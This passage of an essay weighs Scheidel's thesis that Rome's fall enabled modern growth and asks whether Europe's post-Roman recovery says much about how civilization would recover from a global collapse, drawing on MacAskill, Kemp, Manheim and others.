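Part of his explanation is tax. Chinese conquerors took over a working land tax that could pay for large armies. In western Europe the Roman land tax withered, and kings rewarded their followers with land, which left the kings weaker. Roman emperors had held power in their own hands, but soon lords had the soldiers, the Church had religious authority, and merchants ran increasingly independent towns. Another part is geography. Chinese states near the steppe needed big armies against mounted nomads, and most of the dynasties that unified China came from that frontier. Western Europe was too far from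 the steppe to face the same constant pressure.

Weak kings had to bargain with their nobles and towns for money, which gave rise to parliaments. From about 1500, rulers had more resources and fought each other harder. States that could borrow cheaply or build better ships had an advantage, and their rivals copied them. Thinkers banned by one ruler could publish in the next country, and navigators turned down by one court could try another. Scheidel thinks the Dutch Republic and England gained most because they built strong states while keeping their medieval limits on royal power. Scheidel (2020) writes that Rome's collapse may have been "the best thing that ever happened to humanity".

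Other scholars trace industrialization to colonies, scientific culture or representative government. Scheidel accepts that any of these may have been the immediate cause, but argues that each depended on a divided Europe. He therefore claims that division was necessary for modern growth, but not that it was sufficient.

### Objections and replies

More than a thousand years passed between the fall of the Western Roman Empire and the Industrial Revolution. Stephen Davies, in *Good Riddance to the Roman Empire*, his review of Scheidel's book for Reason, sees this delay as the book's main weakness, because competition that drives innovation should have worked sooner. Scheidel's explanation, which Labaree (2020) quotes at length in *Escape from Rome*, is that medieval rulers controlled too little to compete hard for long. That accounts for the delay, but it also makes the benefit of the fall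 depend on much later developments. Europe had to stay divided, its kingdoms had to become strong, and a few of them had to do so without crushing their parliaments.

It is also hard to know what a surviving Rome would have done. A large market with safe seas and one currency might have produced new technology eventually. Scheidel's best evidence against this is Byzantium, the half of the empire that did survive. Koyama reports his argument that a lasting Roman Empire would have resembled Byzantium, which regulated its economy, managed its Church, and had no parliaments or public debt. Scheidel also points to fifteenth-century China, where the Ming court sent out huge fleets and then stopped. No rival Chinese ruler could take over the project, as Spain took on Columbus's voyage after Portugal turned him down.

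The contrast with China is less clear than this suggests. The historian Tonio Andrade notes that China was often divided and at war before 1683, yet it didn't industrialize then. But he agrees that rivalry between states drove military innovation, and Turchin cites research showing that Chinese gunpowder weapons developed fastest when the country was divided. Competition seems to encourage invention in many places, but it led to industry only in Europe.

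Koyama, an economic historian, finds the argument fairly persuasive but says nobody can yet measure how much political division mattered compared with other causes. Paolo Tedesco's 2021 review in Jacobin, *The Roman Road to Capitalism and the Rise of the West*, explains that this is partly because different parts of the world influenced one another as they modernized, so they can't be treated as separate experiments.

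Turchin, who has worked with Scheidel, thinks historians should test their "what ifs" with explicit mathematical models. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues built one that divides Eurasia into hexagons, gives each its real terrain and farming potential, and simulates wars between them. In the simulations, Europe usually stayed divided and China always united. But of the 49 starting points from which the model unified China, only one was near Xi'an, the most common starting point in real history, so the model may be getting the right result for the wrong reasons.

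The economic historian Jan Luiten van Zanden (2020) raises the most damaging objection in *Walter Scheidel, Escape from Rome*. He argues that western European families were less patriarchal than those of the great Asian empires and divided inheritances between sons, and that people raised in such households made poor subjects for an empire. In his view, Rome was a brief exception in a region where political division was normal. If so, Europe would have been divided anyway, and the collapse did not open the way to modern growth.

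Scheidel accepts much of this. He too calls Rome's success a bigger anomaly than the later failures to repeat it, and he asks, only as conjecture, whether a Europe that had never known Rome would have industrialized just the same. His book is less clear about the rival explanation. Van Zanden says Scheidel concedes that Europe's unusual marriage customs don't fit his theory easily, while Koyama quotes Scheidel as saying that even explanations based on population depend on how European states formed. *In defense of big history* (2021) doesn't settle this, because it is Scheidel's reply to criticism from the archaeologist Richard Hodges, whom he accuses of ignoring the book's chapters on China and modern growth.

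Scheidel makes a strong case that a lasting Roman Empire would have hindered modern growth, but a weaker case that the empire's fall produced that growth. The collapse would count as a benefit only if the weaker claim were true, and even then only for people born many centuries later.

### A recovery without Rome

If Scheidel is right at least that Europe's later growth depended on nobody rebuilding a lasting empire, "recovery" is a slightly misleading word for what happened. Production and population returned to their old levels, but the political order that had supported them in AD 150 never did.

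If resilience means restoring what was lost, China was more resilient than Europe. It regained a unified state after about three centuries of division, and under the Song dynasty, around 1100, it scored about as high on Morris's index as Rome had. But Scheidel argues that this recovery closed off China's route to industry. A society's ability to rebuild its old order is therefore separate from its chance of industrializing, and the two may even work against each other.

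This weakens the Roman case as support for MacAskill's conclusion, which is about regaining industry. Europe's recovery shows that a region can regain the level of a rich farming society, which China and others also did several times. The step to industry happened once, in north-western Europe. If it required rival states that no conqueror united, then regaining Rome's level did not guarantee going beyond it.

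## What can a regional collapse tell us about a global one?

Western Europe had outside help in its recovery. In centuries when few people in the West could read Greek, scholars in the Eastern Roman Empire and the Islamic world kept copying and extending Greek science, and westerners later learned much of it from them. After a global collapse, there might be no outside society to provide such help. This is the most obvious reason to doubt that Europe's recovery is a good guide to the world's.

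### What Europe got from its neighbours

Ptolemy wrote the *Almagest*, the standard ancient work on astronomy, in Greek in second-century Alexandria. Scholars in Baghdad translated it into Arabic in the ninth century. Gerard of Cremona, an Italian who went to Toledo to find it, translated the Arabic into Latin around 1175. Medicine took a similar route. Hunayn ibn Ishaq, a Christian physician in Baghdad, and his circle translated roughly a hundred works by the Greek doctor Galen. Three books of Apollonius's *Conics*, on the ellipse and related curves, survive only in Arabic. Europeans also got Indian numerals and Chinese paper, among other things Rome had never had, from the Islamic world.

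The West recovered much of its own law from Byzantium. In 533 the emperor Justinian's lawyers issued the *Digest*, a huge selection from the writings of earlier Roman jurists. Westerners had almost forgotten it by the late eleventh century, when teachers at Bologna began to lecture on it. It then became a foundation of legal training across much of Europe. Manuel Chrysoloras, a Byzantine diplomat, taught Greek in Florence from 1397, and most of Plato's dialogues reached western readers in manuscripts from the East.

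The importance of the translations is easy to overstate. Western monks saved most of the Latin literature that survives, and farmers and smiths didn't need scholars in Baghdad to teach them their trades. Europe's population was also back at its Roman peak by about 1000, well before Gerard reached Toledo, so the translations can't explain that recovery. They probably mattered a good deal for later science and law, and so perhaps for industry.

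In *A (Very) Short History of the Collapse of Civilizations*, the risk researcher David Manheim (Davidmanheim 2020) points out that recovery took centuries even though Frankish kings, German emperors and Muslim scholars all tried to build on parts of what Rome had left. A global collapse, he argues, would plausibly leave "no outsiders or successors to pick up the baton". He contrasts this with Europe after 1945 and the former Soviet bloc after communism, where a working world economy absorbed the shock and living standards recovered within about a lifetime.

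The closest ancient parallel to a collapse that leaves no neighbours to learn from came around 1200 BC, when a group of trading kingdoms around the eastern Mediterranean broke down within a century. Kemp (2025), in *Goliath's Curse*, treats that group as a small version of today's connected world. But even this collapse left the Greeks neighbours to learn from. They lost their script, Linear B, along with their palaces, and when they began to write again some four centuries later, they adapted the alphabet of the Phoenicians, whose trading cities on the coast of modern Lebanon had survived.

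Manheim also thinks the historical record may understate how often societies would collapse if left to themselves, because stronger neighbours often conquered weak ones first. No outside power could take over a failing global civilization. A commenter, MichaelA, replied that invaders also caused many collapses, so a world without them might be safer. Manheim accepted that a longer treatment should cover both effects. Neither estimated the size of these effects, so it is hard to say whether the record understates or overstates the risk of global collapse.

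### Would books and tools be enough?

Survivors of a modern catastrophe could relearn lost knowledge from libraries, as medieval Europeans did from their neighbours. In the notes to *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill counts at least 230,000 libraries in countries such as Mexico, Indonesia and Ghana, which might escape a nuclear war because they have no defence pact with a nuclear power. Survivors would also have high-yielding maize, which took thousands of years to breed from a wild grass. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to restarting civilization, argues in 80,000 Hours' interview collection *Rebuilding after apocalypse* (2025) that some discoveries took centuries to make but make sense as soon as somebody explains them, so survivors could skip much of the trial and error.

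Written instructions are a good safeguard against the loss of knowledge, but the Roman West had mainly lost trade. Britain's potters probably gave up the wheel because too few customers remained to support a specialist, and a manual would not have brought those customers back. Similarly, a book can explain how to make an antibiotic, but a valley of ten thousand farmers can't support all the trades needed to make one.

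Physical remains also don't last as long as books. Many Roman concrete buildings still stand, but MacAskill notes that modern reinforced concrete starts to degrade after only twenty years. Survivors could salvage steel from the ruins, but they couldn't count on living and working in them for long.

A catastrophe might also spare whole regions. Australia's farms produce six times as many calories as its people eat, and New Zealand's produce four times as many as its people eat. If such places kept their industry, they could help everyone else recover, as Baghdad and Constantinople helped the West. But the event wouldn't then be a global collapse in MacAskill's sense, because industrial technology would have survived somewhere. The possibility of spared regions is therefore a reason to think a global collapse unlikely, but not evidence that people would recover from one.

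### A farmer and a city-dweller

Kemp estimates that about 90% of the Roman Empire's people were farmers even at its height. A farmer in Gaul in 550 ate grain from his own fields and saved part of the harvest for seed. He drew water from a well or stream, burned local wood, and fed his ox on local pasture. He had to buy iron tools from a smith and salt from a seller, but he could put off either purchase for months.

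People in modern cities eat food grown far away with diesel and factory-made fertilizer. Their tap water depends on pumps, most of which need electricity. Power stations need fuel and spare parts, and the firms that supply them need working banks and telephones. A long failure in any of these can stop the others, and few city-dwellers have the land, seed or skill to feed themselves within a season.

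Past collapses tended to hit towns much harder than the countryside, and Kemp says a peasant in Spain may barely have noticed the fall of Rome. But over half the world's people have lived in towns and cities since 2007–8, and Kemp expects the share to reach about two-thirds by 2050. The average European now uses around 230,000 kilocalories of energy a day, more than seven times Morris's estimate for the Roman core. Three grasses (wheat, rice and maize) supply about two-thirds of the world's food energy.

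Kemp's larger argument is that modern societies have become parts of one system. *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer's profile of Kemp, describes his image of a "rungless ladder", on which people who have climbed higher have further to fall. The same system has created new dangers, including roughly 10,000 nuclear warheads and warming that Kemp puts at ten times the speed of the warming that caused the largest known mass extinction. *Remember David* (Resilience, 2026), Chris Smaje's review of Kemp's book, concludes that collapses of single societies have become rarer, while the risk of one that affects everybody is growing. If that is right, civilization's survival after the fall of Western Rome is a weaker guide to the future, since Constantinople and Aksum survived partly because they didn't depend on Gaul.

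MacAskill's best evidence on the other side is that about two billion people in developing countries still live in small farm households, most of them on less than two hectares. That is around thirty times the population Kemp gives for the Roman Empire at its peak. Many of these farmers buy seed and fertilizer and would harvest less without them, but they know how to raise a crop by hand. Kemp's evidence about cities is therefore a strong reason to expect an enormous death toll, but a weaker reason to expect that the survivors' descendants would never rebuild.

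Kemp's modern example is Somalia, where he concludes that people were better off stateless after the government fell in 1991. Over about a decade, deaths in childbirth dropped by 30% and extreme poverty by almost 20%, and Somalis did better on most measures than their neighbours. But the rest of the world went on working, so Somalis could still trade and buy medicines from abroad. School enrolment and adult literacy, which matter for keeping technical knowledge alive, got worse, mainly because western donors withdrew their money. Somalia therefore shows that people can manage without a state, but not how they would manage without an outside world.

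Kemp argues that history is still relevant despite the differences between modern and past societies. He regards today's world as an intensified version of the old one, with more energy, denser populations and more hierarchy. Roman is more cautious, and writes that modern society's internal workings are more complex than those of any historical example. If so, that counts equally against confident pessimism and confident optimism based on Rome.

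### Numbers, industry and coal

MacAskill admits in a note that his comparison between 80 million survivors and the world of 2500 BC has a weakness, because a population that has crashed to 80 million is in a different position from one that has grown to that size. As an analogy, he says that he was perfectly healthy when he weighed twenty kilograms at the age of six, but would surely die if his weight dropped to that now. The people of 2500 BC had customs, tools and trade that suited their numbers, whereas survivors of a crash would inherit a system built for eight billion people.

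Survivors of a global collapse might stay few for a long time. MacAskill's figures imply that the world's population grew by about 0.04% a year between 10,000 BC and AD 1700. At that rate, 80 million people would take about 11,500 years to become eight billion, compared with about 460 years at 1% a year. The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears argue in *Depopulation and Longtermism* (2025) that populations don't grow back automatically and that technological progress itself depends on having many people. If they are right, a small population could stay small because it had too few people to invent or maintain the technology it needed to grow.

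The fall of Western Rome tells us little about a global catastrophe in which far more people die. Europe's population fell by somewhat less than 30% over four centuries. Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied recovery from catastrophes, told 80,000 Hours about three scenarios, in which 50%, 90% and 99.99% of people die. The last would leave about 800,000 people in the world. She found that the kind of disaster affects the chance of both collapse and recovery, since a nuclear war, unlike a pandemic, destroys buildings. Even her mildest scenario is much deadlier than any past collapse, none of which killed more than 20% of humanity, according to A Happier World.

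The Americas are a better test of what people can do without outside help. Kemp told The Great Simplification (2025), a podcast, that states arose separately in five parts of the world, two of them in the Americas, typically about 3,000 years after farming intensified. That is much stronger evidence than Rome that survivors could rebuild farming states on their own. But by 1500 people in the Americas had farmed for thousands of years and were, MacAskill writes, "not close to having industrial technology". He says nobody knows when, or even if, they would have industrialized without Europeans. He still thinks survivors would face fewer barriers, because knowledge of industrial processes would very likely remain available. That seems right, but it again assumes that books could make up for the loss of a large economy.

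MacAskill also worries about the supply of easily reached coal. Survivors would probably struggle to make solar panels or large wind turbines at first, so they might have to start with coal. A Happier World concludes that 80 million people without accessible coal would find it extremely hard to industrialize, and recommends closing coal plants quickly, which would leave more coal in the ground. Charcoal could replace some of it, as it still does in part of Brazil's iron industry, but the supply of wood limits how much anyone can make. Scrap steel would also save a lot of smelting. The Roman case can't show whether survivors could industrialize without accessible coal, because the Romans left nearly all of Europe's coal in the ground.

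### Who is asking

Anyone who asks the question as MacAskill does in *What We Owe the Future* already lives in an industrial world, so the history they look back on must have led to industry. If Europe's recovery had been the only possible route there, everyone who asked would see a recovered Europe, whether such recoveries are common or extremely rare. Seeing one would then be no evidence of how common they are.

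But industry might have arisen somewhere else, perhaps in China, and scholars there could then have studied a Europe that had stayed poor ever since Rome fell. Europe's recovery is therefore still some evidence that civilization is resilient, though weaker evidence than if scholars had been equally likely to ask the question whether or not Europe recovered.

The choice of Rome also biases the evidence, because a list of famous collapses will favour places whose heirs grew rich enough to write about them. Kemp compares Rome with Cahokia, a city of 10,000 to 15,000 people on the Mississippi about a thousand years ago. Cahokia lost half its population within fifty years, and people later abandoned the site and much of the surrounding region. Dozens of later kingdoms imitated Rome, but nobody rebuilt Cahokia, and the Native Americans of the area have no stories about it. Cahokia isn't a clear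 case of failed recovery, though, because Europeans arrived only a couple of centuries after people left.

A worked example, with purely illustrative numbers, shows how much these objections matter. Suppose someone is 80% confident that a global civilization would recover from a collapse, and then learns that Europe recovered after Rome. If global civilization is resilient in this sense, Europe's recovery was 95% likely. If it isn't, Europe's recovery was still 85% likely, because Europe had neighbours and kept its farmers, and because people in an industrial world are more likely to find a recovered Europe behind them. Bayes' theorem gives:

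P(resilient, given Europe's recovery) = (0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.85) ≈ 0.82

Confidence that global civilization is resilient rises from 80% to about 82%. Suppose instead that Europe had recovered without outside help, and that this was 90% likely if global civilization is resilient and 30% likely if it isn't. Confidence would then rise from 80% to about 92%.

Most of the disagreement over Rome is about the 85% figure. Someone who thinks Europe's neighbours mattered less might put it at 60%, which gives a result of about 86%. It would take about ten independent recoveries as uninformative as Europe's to raise confidence from 80% to 92%, and most real recoveries are not independent, because those regions had neighbours too. A failure to recover would have been more informative, since on the original numbers it would have cut confidence from 80% to about 57%.

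### What kind of world would recover?

In a comment on A Happier World's summary, Haydn Belfield explains why he cares most about the ethics and politics of a recovered world. He thinks that extinction after a collapse and a permanent collapse are both unlikely, though he doesn't rule either out. But the systems that came to dominate the recovered world, he thinks, might be much worse for later progress than today's.

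Europe's recovery gives some support to that worry. North-western Europe had regained Rome's level on Morris's index by the early eighteenth century, when British merchants were buying enslaved Africans in large numbers. The British Empire bought more than three million people during the transatlantic trade, according to MacAskill's notes to What We Owe The Future. He also cites an estimate that well over three-quarters of humanity lived in some form of slavery or serfdom at the end of the eighteenth century. Europeans did not have to give up slavery to recover Rome's wealth, and abolition came later, after long political campaigns that could have failed.

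Wismayer reports Kemp's view that violent hierarchies always came back stronger after a collapse. Kemp told The Great Simplification that they need resources that rulers can easily see, steal and store, weapons that a small group can control, and land that people can't easily leave. After a global catastrophe, survivors would probably live on grain, the easiest food to tax, and whoever held the remaining weapons would have a great advantage. But survivors would also have a lot of empty land to escape to. Kemp's theory therefore doesn't clearly predict tyranny in the first generations, though the danger would grow as the land filled up.

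MacAskill has since moved closer to Belfield's question. In *Better Futures*, his 2025 essay series, he separates the chance that civilization survives from how good the future would be if it did, and argues that people who care about the long term should give more attention to the latter. On that view, a collapse could still do permanent harm if survivors regained all their lost technology but rebuilt under a lasting dictatorship. That outcome would count as a recovery in an estimate of the chance of unrecovered collapse.
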